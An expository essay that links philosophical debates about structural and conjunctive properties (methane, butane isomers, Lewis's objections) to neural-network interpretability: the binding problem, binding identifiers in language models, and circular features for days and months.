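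Arrangement usually matters for a structural property. For example, one carbon atom and four hydrogen atoms aren't methane unless they are bonded. But some structural properties don't depend on arrangement. Armstrong's example is "just two electrons", which is true of any two electrons, even at opposite ends of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Properties* (1999, revised 2025) adds having a mass of 1 kg. An object with this mass has parts with smaller masses, and those parts don't have to be related in any special way.

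Anyone who believes in structural properties has to explain why every methane molecule must contain a carbon atom. The explanation seems easy if being carbon is literally part of being methane, since nothing can have the whole without the part. The dispute is mostly about whether being carbon can literally be part of being methane.

### Why believe in structural properties?

Armstrong thought structural properties could explain why lengths resemble each other, if shorter lengths are parts of longer ones. They could also appear in laws of nature about complex things and serve as natural kinds such as water or gold. Fisher points out that each use gives a reason to believe in structural properties only to someone who accepts the theory that goes with it.

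Armstrong's main argument was more general. Molecules consist of atoms, atoms of protons and other particles, and protons of quarks. For all we know, quarks have parts too, and so on without end. If being a proton consists of properties of quarks, and those of properties of still smaller things, then no property in this series is simple. Someone who believed only in simple properties would have none to describe such a world. David Lewis, the best-known critic of structural properties, considered this the strongest reason to accept them.

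In *The Possibility of Onion Worlds*, J. Robert G. Williams (2007) argues that an endlessly layered world doesn't require structural properties, because its properties could all be emergent. An emergent property belongs to a whole but has no constituents, and only a law of nature, or even chance, connects it with the properties of the parts. Consciousness is an example if, as the philosopher David Chalmers thinks, a physical copy of our world could lack it.

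Armstrong and Lewis both accepted that emergent properties are possible. Williams therefore imagines one, "proton*", which all protons have and nothing else does. A law of nature might ensure that every suitable group of quarks has proton*, but quarks could exist in the same arrangement without it, and something with no parts could have it. If the world has endless layers and every layer is like this, no property has constituents. Williams adds that the same reply works against using endless complexity to argue for conjunctive properties.

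The reply refutes the claim that structural properties are unavoidable, but it requires a separate law or coincidence to keep each pair of neighbouring layers in agreement. With structural properties, the layers would agree automatically.

### Lewis's objection

In 1986 Lewis argued that nobody can give a coherent account of how structural properties are composed. Garbacz (2020), in *An Analysis of the Debate over Structural Universals*, shows how his argument could threaten universals of every kind. If there are universals, all of them may be structural. In that case, if structural universals make no sense, no universals do. Williams's reply would block this argument, because it allows endless complexity without structural universals.

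Lewis considered three conceptions of structural properties. On the linguistic conception, a structural property is built from simple properties, much as a sentence is built from words. Lewis rejected this conception because it requires simple properties and so can't allow for endless complexity.

On the pictorial conception, the property of being methane has parts that match the parts of the molecule, like a ball-and-stick model. It would then have the property of being hydrogen as a part four times over. Lewis found this unintelligible, because there is only one property of being hydrogen. A chair can have four legs because they are four different objects.

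Counting each constituent only once doesn't help. Methane and butane would then both consist of hydrogen, carbon and bonding, even though they are different substances. This breaks uniqueness of composition, the rule in classical mereology (the standard theory of parts and wholes) that the same parts can't make up two different wholes.

Even if a property could have the same part several times, there would still be pairs like butane and isobutane:

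| | Butane | Isobutane |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen atoms | 10 | 10 |
| Carbon atoms | 4 | 4 |
| Bonds | 13 | 13 |
| Carbon atoms with bonds to three other carbons | 0 | 1 |

The carbon atoms form a chain in butane and a fork in isobutane. The two molecules differ only in the last row, which describes arrangement, even though the first three rows list every constituent and its count.

A full record of which atoms are bonded to which would distinguish these two, but it isn't always enough. Garbacz gives the example of ethane, whose two halves can twist around the bond between the carbon atoms. Its "staggered" and "eclipsed" forms have the same atoms and bonds, and differ only in the relative positions of the hydrogens. Some molecules also come in two mirror-image forms with the same bonds.

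Lewis considered saving the pictorial conception by supposing that methane has four "amphibians" as parts. Each would be a separate copy of hydrogen, neither quite a property nor quite a particular thing. He thought this too strange to take seriously.

That leaves the magical conception, on which the property of being methane has no parts but still guarantees the presence of carbon. Lewis calls it magical because, if being methane and being carbon are wholly distinct properties, nothing explains why anything that is methane must have a part that is carbon.

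### Replies and their costs

Armstrong's answer used states of affairs, each of which is a thing having a property or several things standing in a relation. A methane molecule involves nine of them, one for each of its four hydrogen atoms, one for its carbon atom, and one for each of its four bonds. If we leave out the particular atoms and keep only the types of states, we get the property of being methane. Hydrogen can occur four times because four different states can be of the same type.

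The account also has to specify when two states involve the same atom. In methane, all four bonds involve the same carbon. In *Structural universals and formal relations* (2002), Pagès criticises Armstrong's version and adds formal relations between the particular things. Relations of identity and difference between atoms allow the account to distinguish butane from isobutane.

Lewis objected that counting states gives us information about molecules, not about the property itself. He also thought that states of affairs break the uniqueness rule just as structural properties do, since Plato's kicking Socrates and Socrates' kicking Plato are different states with the same constituents. Armstrong accepted this and concluded that there is a second kind of composition besides ordinary parthood. Kris McDaniel has defended him by arguing that this second kind still behaves like parthood in important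 ways. For example, a part of a part is still a part. Accepting it is therefore a considerable commitment only for people who don't already believe in states of affairs.

John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter tried to explain structural properties without treating other properties as their parts. In a methane molecule, the property of being hydrogen has four times as many instances as the property of being carbon. They proposed that the property of being methane, by its nature, stands in a pattern of such proportions to hydrogen, carbon and bonding, and that this explains why every methane molecule contains carbon.

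Lewis replied in a letter that the proposal was still magical, and compared it to an account of negation. Suppose everything has exactly one of the properties F and G, and someone explains this by saying that G stands in the negation relation to F. We would still want to know why that relation between the properties constrains which objects have them. Bigelow and Pargetter answered that parthood is no less mysterious than proportion. Their account also needs more than the basic ratios, which are the same for butane and isobutane. It would have to include proportions for more specific properties, such as being a carbon atom with three carbon neighbours.

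In *Mereology, Modality and Magic*, Hawley (2010) offers the kind of account that Lewis thought impossible. As Fisher explains it, she keeps the idea that properties have parts but gives up the uniqueness rule, so different properties can have the same parts. Many philosophers already accept that a statue and the lump of clay it is made from are different things with the same parts. Similarly, methane and butane could both consist of hydrogen, carbon and bonding, each counted once.

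Hawley can also explain why methane requires carbon. If a whole is close to identical with its parts, it can't be present without them. *Structural properties, mereology, and modal magic* (2018) argues that structural properties aren't identical to their constituents in any sense strong enough for this explanation to work.

Hawley distinguishes methane from butane by saying that different composition relations connect them to their shared parts. This requires a new relation for each structural property that shares all its parts with others, so the theory has to take many relations as basic. Forrest's *The mereology of structural universals* (2016) could reduce the number by building structural properties with three operations. One joins properties together, another makes two places in a relation refer to the same thing, and a third works like the word "some". For example, joining "x has a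 bond with y" to "y is carbon" and then applying "some" to y gives "x has a bond with some carbon atom". Fisher thinks such a theory may have to take too many complicated notions as basic, so it isn't clear that Forrest's approach is an improvement.

Karen Bennett allows a property to have the same part more than once. In her theory, a whole has slots, and something is part of the whole if it fills one of them. Methane has nine slots, of which hydrogen fills four, carbon one, and bonding four. She also tried to preserve the spirit of uniqueness with a rule that composite things are identical if they have exactly the same slots. Fisher objects that butane and isobutane have equally many slots, 27 each, so the rule would make them a single property. Bennett could drop the rule, but her theory would then lose one of its main attractions.

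These accounts make Lewis's charge of incoherence look too strong, and Fisher concludes that several consistent theories are available. But the isomers show that none of these theories can rely only on a list of atoms and bonds. Javier Kalhat, for instance, preserves uniqueness by adding the arrangement as a further constituent. This works only if butane and isobutane have different arrangements as constituents, so the arrangement must be specified in enough detail to distinguish the two molecules.

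### Is a conjunction anything beyond its conjuncts?

Conjunctive properties are less puzzling than structural ones, but it's harder to see why anyone needs them. Philosophers who want only the properties science needs tend to think that if an object is blue and square, we add nothing by saying it also has the property of being blue and square. Those who want a property for every meaning accept conjunctive properties, and usually accept "not blue" and "blue or square" as well.

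Armstrong belonged to the first camp and rejected negative and disjunctive properties, but he accepted conjunctive ones. One reason was again the possibility of endless complexity. F might be the conjunction of G and H, G the conjunction of I and J, and so on. D. H. Mellor objected that this argument assumes what it should prove.

Teresa Britton argued in 2012 that complex properties are just the sum of their parts. Muggy weather, for example, is hot and humid, and on her view nothing has to hold the two properties together. *Hylomorphism and Complex Properties*, which defends the Aristotelian view that wholes need a form as well as matter, recounts one of her arguments, that heat and humidity cannot be rearranged because both are present everywhere the weather is muggy.

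The paper accepts that she may be right about mugginess but gives butane as a counterexample to the general claim. It also describes a tuna that loses its fins in a net. If being a tuna were just the sum of being finned, predatory and good for sushi, the animal would stop being a tuna when it lost its fins, which is hard to believe. So a list of typical attributes may not give a property's constituents, even when all the attributes belong to the same object.

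Other philosophers deny that properties have constituents. They say that the phrase "blue and spherical" has parts, and we wrongly assume that the property must have parts too. There is no simple way to test this for properties in general, because we pick out most of them with words.

It isn't obvious which properties are simple. In *Logically Simple Properties and Relations*, Plate (2016) thinks it implausible that everyday words such as "desk", "water" or even "black" stand for simple properties. He also doesn't assume that a state of affairs has only one analysis into basic constituents.

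A property can look simple or composite depending on which properties we start with. Call an object "matched" if it is both blue and square or neither. "Matched" then looks like a composite of "blue" and "square". But if we start with "blue" and "matched", "square" looks like the composite, because an object is square exactly when it is both blue and matched or neither. The two definitions are equally short, and logic gives no reason to prefer one. Something else has to make "square" the simpler property, such as its role in explaining what objects do.

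### What carries over to features

These philosophers weren't writing about neural networks, so any lesson for features rests on an analogy they haven't endorsed. The analogy is still useful because researchers who list features are also trying to describe a whole by its constituents.

Accepting conjunctive features doesn't commit anyone to accepting structural ones. A network could have a feature for "blue square" without one for "a blue square left of a red circle", and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. Researchers also need to say what a feature is true of. In a picture with several objects, "blue" usually means that the picture contains something blue. The conjunction of "contains something blue" and "contains something square" is then true of a picture of a red square beside a blue circle, even though it contains no blue square.

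Whether the "_6 + _9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a conjunction depends on what it is a property of. If it is a property of the whole prompt, it is a conjunction, because the prompt has one number that ends in 6 and one that ends in 9. If it is a property of the pair of numbers, it is closer to "just two electrons", because ending in 6 and ending in 9 are properties of different numbers, and the order of those numbers doesn't affect the sum.

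"Einstein" is a similar example to the tuna. A text about Einstein's violin playing is still about Einstein, even if it never mentions science. If the network's Einstein feature is active on such a text while its scientist feature is not, then "Einstein" isn't strictly a conjunction that includes "scientist". It may be a feature that usually occurs with features such as "scientist". Researchers can check this by choosing texts that leave out one attribute at a time.

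The isomers suggest that a description can list every simple feature and still leave something out. For example, if a picture shows two objects side by side, each with one of three colours and one of three shapes, there are 81 possible pictures. The table shows how well three kinds of description distinguish them.

| What the description lists | Different descriptions | Most pictures with the same description |
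|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes present | 36 | 4 |
| Colour and shape combinations present | 45 | 2 |
| Combination at each position | 81 | 1 |

The top row uses every simple colour and shape, but it can't distinguish a blue square and a red circle from a blue circle and a red square. Conjunctive features can, but they still don't show which object is on the left. Adding "left of" to the list wouldn't help, because every picture contains one object to the left of another, just as both isomers contain thirteen bonds.

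How much a description must include about arrangement depends on what the network does with the pictures. If the network only has to identify the objects, the middle row is enough. If it has to identify which object is on the left, something in the network must carry that information, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete.

Vectors remove one of Lewis's difficulties but not the other. A network can easily include the same constituent four times, by adding its direction four times:

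methane = 4 d(hydrogen) + d(carbon) + 4 d(bond)

The result is intelligible, though it could be ambiguous, because a later layer might not be able to distinguish four hydrogen atoms from one hydrogen feature at four times the strength. However, butane and isobutane are both represented as 10 d(hydrogen) + 4 d(carbon) + 13 d(bond). A network that stored only these sums would represent the two substances identically. To distinguish them, it would also need to record how their atoms are arranged.

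### A lowest level has to be found

Properties might be made of simpler properties without end, so the existence of a lowest level is an assumption. Part of this assumption is safe for a neural network, because breaking its features into smaller ones must eventually stop as long as no feature is a constituent of itself, even indirectly. The network stores finitely many numbers with finite precision, so it has only finitely many distinct activation patterns to represent things with.

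This guarantees much less than the search for irreducible features requires. The process might stop at units nobody can interpret, or at different units depending on where it began, as with "blue", "square" and "matched". Bereska and Gavves define a feature as something that can't be broken down further. That definition is useful only if the network uses a particular set of smallest units, and researchers have to show this for each network.

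Williams's emergent properties raise another possibility to rule out, that features at two levels reliably occur together without one being a constituent of the other. A network might learn to activate "scientist" whenever it activates "Einstein" because the two go together in its training data. A researcher who found both features together could then infer something about the data and the learned connection, but not what "Einstein" consists of.

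### Where the analogy fails

When two accounts of the property of being methane agree about every possible molecule, philosophers have little to compare except each theory's drawbacks, because no experiment can remove carbon from the property itself. Interpretability researchers, however, can read a network's weights and test rival accounts of a feature by changing activations.

This also makes the magical conception much less objectionable for a network. Suppose "blue square" has its own direction, unrelated to the direction for "blue", but the network still treats blue squares as blue. This could be because training gave both directions similar weights in the next layer. That connection isn't necessary, so it might be missing for some outputs, and a researcher can check the weights to find out. If the vector for "blue square" instead contains the vector for "blue", a layer that reads "blue"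 will respond to "blue square" without a separate connection. This resembles Lewis's pictorial explanation of why methane requires carbon.

A property that is basic in the world need not be basic in a network, and vice versa. Being water is a standard example of a structural property, since water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. But a small language model trained on children's stories could represent water without representing either element, so its feature for water might be simple. Electric charge may be among the simplest properties in physics, but a network could represent it through a mixture of features for batteries, lightning and exam questions.

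A researcher therefore can't use chemistry to decide whether a model's "methane" feature has "carbon" as a constituent. One test would be to remove the "carbon" feature while the model answers questions that depend on methane's composition, such as what burning it produces. The answers shouldn't require the word "carbon", since the model might then fail only because it couldn't produce that word. If the answers stayed correct, the model might be recalling them as separate facts about methane or storing information about carbon somewhere the researcher hadn't looked.

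## When the arrangement of features matters: the binding problem

Suppose a picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and a network represents it by adding up four simple features:

x = b + d(red) + d(square) + d(blue) + d(circle)

A picture of a blue square and a red circle gives the same x as a picture of a red square and a blue circle, because the network adds the same four vectors for both. The sum doesn't show which colour goes with which shape. Researchers call this the binding problem.

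This problem is worse than XOR, which one extra neuron could fix. Here the two pictures produce identical activations, so no later layer can tell them apart. As with the isomers, the parts are the same but their arrangement differs, and the vector does not record the arrangement. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued from similar difficulties that neural networks are intrinsically limited in expressing relations. Many replies propose ways of combining vectors that preserve the arrangement, and *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* surveys the main proposals.

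### Storing the pairs

Conjunctive features can solve the problem only if their directions are more than the sums of their parts' directions. If d(red square) is just d(red) + d(square), and likewise for the other pairs, the two pictures still have equal sums. The choice between the simple and conjunctive inventories could be just a matter of description for pictures of one object, but not for pictures of two. If a network can distinguish the two pictures using a single activation, that activation must contain more than the simple directions.

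The cost rises quickly with the number of attributes, up to the ten billion full conjunctions in the economy argument. A network could store only pairs of values, but pairs stop being enough once a scene has four objects:

| Scene 1 | Scene 2 |
|---|---|
| big red square | small red square |
| big blue circle | small blue circle |
| small red circle | big red circle |
| small blue square | big blue square |

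Each scene contains every pairing of size with colour, size with shape, and colour with shape exactly once, so a list of pairs is the same for both scenes. To tell them apart, the network would need conjunctions of all three properties.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Paul Smolensky's tensor product, from 1990, builds the representation of a pair out of the vectors for its parts. One part is a filler and the other is the role it fills. The network multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role, which gives a table of products, and then adds up the tables for all the pairs:

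r = Σ filler · roleᵀ

In this example, colours are fillers and shapes are roles, with red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), square = (0.6, 0.8) and circle = (0.8, −0.6).

| Picture | First row of r | Second row of r |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Blue square, red circle | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |

To find the colour of the square, a later layer takes the dot product of each row with the vector for "square". For the first picture, this gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, which is the vector for red. For the second, it gives (0, 1), which is the vector for blue. The answer is exact because the vectors for "square" and "circle" are perpendicular. If they weren't, the answer would also include some of the circle's colour.

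The one-neuron-per-pair code is a special case of the tensor product, in which every colour and every shape has its own neuron and each entry of the table is a neuron for one pair. But the tensor product also works for pairs that are new to the network, since it needs only the vectors for the colour and the shape.

The drawback is size. Two vectors of 512 numbers produce a table of 262,144, and multiplying all ten attributes together brings back the ten billion. It is much cheaper to use the objects as roles:

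r = (d(red) + d(square)) · object₁ᵀ + (d(blue) + d(circle)) · object₂ᵀ

With 100 simple features and two objects, this takes 200 numbers. The network then has to treat one object as the first, and swapping the order changes the representation of the same picture.

Later methods compress the table into a vector of the original length, from which a network can recover the parts approximately. It isn't clear that trained networks do any of this. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a largely negative study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and some signs of tensor products in recurrent networks. If networks do use tensor products, the number of combinations is a problem for sparse autoencoders, because 1,000 simple features give a million possible products. "Inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for an autoencoder to learn while "inspiring architecture" is too rare.

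### Slots, pointers and shared labels

Another way to keep two objects apart is to pass their features through different matrices before adding them:

r = Ax + By

Here x holds the first object's features and y the second's. A transformer's attention heads do something similar when they copy information from one token to another. This scheme needs no extra dimensions, but it gives "red" two directions, A d(red) and B d(red), which increases interference. A sparse autoencoder would probably learn a separate latent for each. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features.

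A transformer has an activation for every token, so it can also keep two related things at separate tokens and store only the connection between them. One option is a pointer, which adds the position of one token to the activation of another. Another is an identifier, a label that both tokens share, as two database records might share a customer number. Researchers have found good evidence that language models use identifiers.

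### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts which state that, for example, Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and then ask for Bob's city. They proposed that the model adds one vector for what a word stands for and another for the pair it belongs to:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
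| Name | f(Alice) + s₁ | f(Bob) + s₂ |
| Country | f(France) + t₁ | f(Thailand) + t₂ |

The vectors s₁ and t₁ identify the first pair, and s₂ and t₂ identify the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose identifier matches his.

If this is right, switching the identifiers should switch the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated t₂ − t₁ by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. They did the same for the names. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta, measured against the pairing in the text.

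| Identifiers switched | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Switching one side reversed the answers, and switching both restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Moving the names' positions past each other also changed little, so the model wasn't just matching items that were next to each other.

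The identifiers also worked in tasks on other subjects. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the identifiers with ones estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with identifiers from a task about fruit and 71% with identifiers from one about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with identifiers from the original task and about 31% with random vectors. They found identifiers in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, but found a different mechanism in one question-answering task.

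Training data seems to affect whether identifiers form. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on two pairs of arbitrary tokens and a question. With varied data, exchanging the identifiers changed the answer 100% of the time. The rate fell to 23% when the vocabulary had only five tokens, and to 44% when each token served only as an entity or only as an attribute in training and took the other role in testing. A plain network without attention also reached 100%, so identifiers don't depend on the transformer's design. However, these networks learned only this task, while a language model uses its dimensions for many other things.

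### What the labels record

In language models, an identifier seems to record order rather than being an arbitrary label. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a subspace that mainly encodes whether an entity or attribute came first, second, third and so on, and showed that changing the activations in this subspace changes which attribute the model retrieves.

Binding by order alone works badly in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (*Mixing Mechanisms*, 2025) used texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. They replaced the activation at the last token with one from a second text, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann. Three possible mechanisms predict different answers after this replacement.

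| Mechanism | What the new activation carries over | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "the group with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

The models used all three mechanisms. With twenty groups in the text, position controlled the answer near the beginning and the end, but explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where the model often picked a neighbouring group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a simple formula and compared its predictions with the answer probabilities of Gemma 2 2B. The formula scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every answer the same probability. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed the same general pattern.

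The reflexive mechanism is needed because a transformer can only attend to earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain "tea", so a model answering "Who loves tea?" can't search for a name whose activation contains "tea". It has to find "Tim" some other way first and then hold a pointer to it. To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first. The model didn't output "cod", but it did when they replaced the activation one layer later.

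A text can also give several facts about each person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that state facts such as where each person was born and where each lives now. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the activation at "Berlin" encoded two numbers along two main directions, one for the person and one for the relation. The two numbers locate the city in a grid of people and relations. When Dai and colleagues moved an answer's activation around the grid, the model's score for that answer was highest in its original cell and fell with distance from it. Disturbing these directions made the model much less accurate, while disturbing random ones had little effect. So the model doesn't need a separate direction for "second person, second relation", because the two numbers already specify the cell.

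Models can also run out of capacity. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a text can contain before recall falls halfway to chance. Among eleven models with up to 3 billion parameters, doubling the size was associated with about 1.8 times as many pairs. But in a cruder test of more models, the limit for the Pythia family stayed between three and six pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain capacity.

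### Two people at one token

Identifiers avoid the equal-sums problem by keeping the pairs at different tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, asked whether a single token can hold information about two people. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of fifteen traits, and trained probes to read every character's trait from the tokens that followed. The probes were right 29.7% of the time with one set of directions for the traits and 47.0% with two. Of the two sets, one mostly read the current character's trait and the other mostly read the previous character's, and they were nearly unrelated (correlation 0.11).

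"Tall" has one direction for the character under discussion and another for the previous one, which looks a lot like the echo features that a pair of matrices would produce.

The model uses the second direction only for some purposes. Suppose the text is "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Bogdan and Lindsey found that changing the information about Alice on Bob's tokens affected the model's answer when asked who came after her. Adding a direction for "the previous character is uncool" at Bob's trait also made the model more likely to report a conflict between neighbours. But changing Alice's trait on Bob's tokens had virtually no effect on the model's answer to whether anyone in the list was tall, because the model used Alice's own tokens for that.

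They also found sentences that bring the equal-sums problem back:

"Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

If a model collects the features related to each object at that object's token, "food" and "drinks" end up with the same four features: "Alice", "prepares", "Bob" and "consumes". Qwen3-32B did little better than chance when asked who prepares what, and several much larger models regularly made mistakes. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the newest models, usually answered correctly even when facts shared a sentence. They may form a conjunctive vector for "Alice prepares", keep the two people in separate slots, or spread the facts over neighbouring tokens. For these two models, Bogdan and Lindsey tested only the answers, so which of these methods they use is unknown.

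### Who gains from this?

The identifier experiments mostly favour simple features. Feng and Steinhardt's vectors were averages over many names and countries, yet they were enough to pair Alice with Thailand. The model could therefore reuse its ordinary features for the two words and record the connection separately, without needing a special vector for "Alice and Thailand".

When the arrangement of features matters, a list of simple features is only part of the explanation. An auditor who finds "Alice", "Bob", "honest" and "lying" active in a model still doesn't know who is lying. The explanation also has to include the identifiers and the attention heads that match them, and neither is a feature of Alice or Bob.

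Composite features are better supported for combinations that recur often. "Michael Jordan" and the digits 6 and 9 appear many times in training, so a model can learn dedicated neurons or features for them. It can't do this in advance for a new pairing, but it could still build a conjunctive vector while reading, as the tensor product does. The sentences about food and drinks are a good place to look for one. Researchers could compare the activation at "food" when Alice prepares and Bob consumes with the activation when they swap roles, while balancing which name comes first. A sum of the four simple features would be the same in both cases. If the activations differ, removing the difference should make the model confuse the two people, provided it relies on that token.

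Someone who chooses the unit of analysis to suit the purpose can ignore binding when sorting texts by subject, because they only need to know which things a text mentions. But for an auditor, binding may be the most important part.

### Vectors with no property to name

Interpretability researchers usually name a latent after what the inputs that activate it most have in common. But an identifier doesn't represent any property of the person or country it marks. Wattenberg and Viégas worried that identifiers might be effectively random from one text to the next, since they only have to be far enough apart to be told apart. If so, neither a probe nor a sparse autoencoder would find a recurring direction.

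The later work makes this less likely, at least for orderly lists. If identifiers record order, "second in the list" is a property of the input, and Dai and colleagues could read it with a linear method. A person might still fail to recognise a latent for this property, because its strongest examples could be "Thailand", "jam" and "Bob", which look like the unrelated triggers of a polysemantic neuron.

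Echo features are easy to misread in a different way. A latent for "the previous character is tall" is active while the text describes Bob, so a label based on the nearby words would probably be about Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that automatic labelling may make this mistake. A researcher who labelled the latent correctly might switch it off to stop the model from calling anyone tall, and find that this had no effect.

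Comparing texts that contain the same words in different pairings would expose many of these errors. Wattenberg and Viégas also suggest looking for a single matrix that turns many latents into their echoes. If researchers found one, they could replace hundreds of separate dictionary entries with one set of simple features and a rule for copying them.

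## Features that are irreducible but need several dimensions

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has one direction and one number for its strength. The days of the week don't fit this form well. A single direction would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours, and seven perpendicular directions would lose the order of the days. A circle keeps the order but needs two dimensions, so a feature might be irreducible without being one-dimensional.

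Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, extend the hypothesis to allow for this:

x ≈ Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is a short list of numbers instead of a single number, and the matrix Vᵢ contains a direction for each one. Since "blue" and "square" could also be combined into a list of two numbers, the equation needs a rule for when a list counts as one feature.

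### When a feature splits

Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides them into two groups, a and b, that meet either of two conditions. Both conditions concern p(a, b), the distribution of the feature's values over the inputs on which it is active. A feature is separable if the groups are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

It is a mixture if, on some share w of those inputs, b is always zero:

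p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b)

Here δ(b) is the distribution with all its probability at b = 0, w lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the distributions on the right must not overlap. A feature is irreducible if no combination of rotation and shift makes it meet either condition.

| Feature | Where its values lie | Separable | Mixture | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on a circle | evenly around a ring | no | no | irreducible |
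| "Blue" and "square", with independent strengths | throughout a square | yes | no | reducible |
| "Blue" and "red", never both | on two perpendicular lines | no | yes | reducible |

Rotating the circle doesn't change it, so checking one pair of axes is enough. The coordinates a and b aren't independent, because b must be 0 when a is 1, but must be 1 or −1 when a is 0. The circle also isn't a mixture, because a straight line crosses it at no more than two points, and two points have zero probability when the data is spread evenly around the circle.

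Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information, in bits, between a and b over all rotations. It is zero if some rotation makes the two independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow strip around a straight line. The strip extends to either side by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. Points spread evenly around a circle score about 0.22, because a strip just inside the circle's edge contains an arc. A high separability index and a low mixture index suggest an irreducible feature.

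### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates. They expected an autoencoder to cover a circle with many latents pointing in similar directions, so they grouped latents by direction. This gave 1,000 clusters from about 25,000 latents in GPT-2 and roughly 2,700 from 65,536 latents in Mistral 7B. They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and looked at their shapes.

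In both GPT-2 and Mistral, one cluster placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did so for the months. GPT-2 also had one for the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. The distance from the centre varied with the feature's strength, so the full shape was closer to a cone. Two dimensions may not be enough, because the circle of months in the word network of Prieto and colleagues also undulates in a third.

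The days cluster in GPT-2 had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475, so almost half of its points fitted in one strip. It still ranked 9th of the 1,000 clusters on the two measures combined, while the years ranked 15th and the months 28th. The measures can help narrow a search, but a person still has to check the results. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 clusters from Mistral and found no other clearly irreducible feature that they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

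### Calculating with the circle

A circle in the activations might play no part in what the model does, so Engels and colleagues tested models on problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". There were 49 problems about days and 144 about months. Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143 of them, Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125, and GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, even though it has circles for both days and months.

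They then fitted a circle to the activations at the word for the day or month. They moved a prompt's point to another position on the circle, for example from Monday to Thursday, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, especially for days. When they also varied the distance from the centre, Mistral's answers indicated that the angle encodes the day.

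The plane the autoencoder found also worked. In its own layer, it shifted the scores by 2.01, slightly less than the 2.58 from a circle fitted directly to the activations. Two layers earlier, it still shifted them by 2.32, while the directly fitted circle had no useful effect. The plane is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one layer or one set of prompts.

Engels and colleagues' interpretation of these results, that the circle is the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, now looks too strong, at least for one closely related model. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into a prompt such as "a+b=", the model produced the expected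 sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September and would have ended at the same point if the model had rotated a twelve-month circle, but they remained distinct.

The earlier interventions fit this account, because moving "August" to another position on the circle would change the number the model adds. The addition also relies on circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues learned these circles from addition problems and used them to steer answers about months, days and hours. So the model seems to compute with multi-dimensional features, but not with the circle of months.

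### A ring or seven points?

Engels and colleagues also asked whether the circle of days is continuous. In Mistral, the activation for "very late on Monday" was closer to Tuesday than the activation for "Monday" was, as if the angle also reflected the time of day.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences that combined each day with 22 clock times. Only 0.2% of the variation between hours lay in the plane of the days. Within that plane, changing the time shifted a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Adding "very rainy" caused shifts similar in size to those from changing the time. Steering the activation halfway to the next day hardly changed the predicted hour, whereas a push of the same size along a time direction outside the plane changed it by one or two hours.

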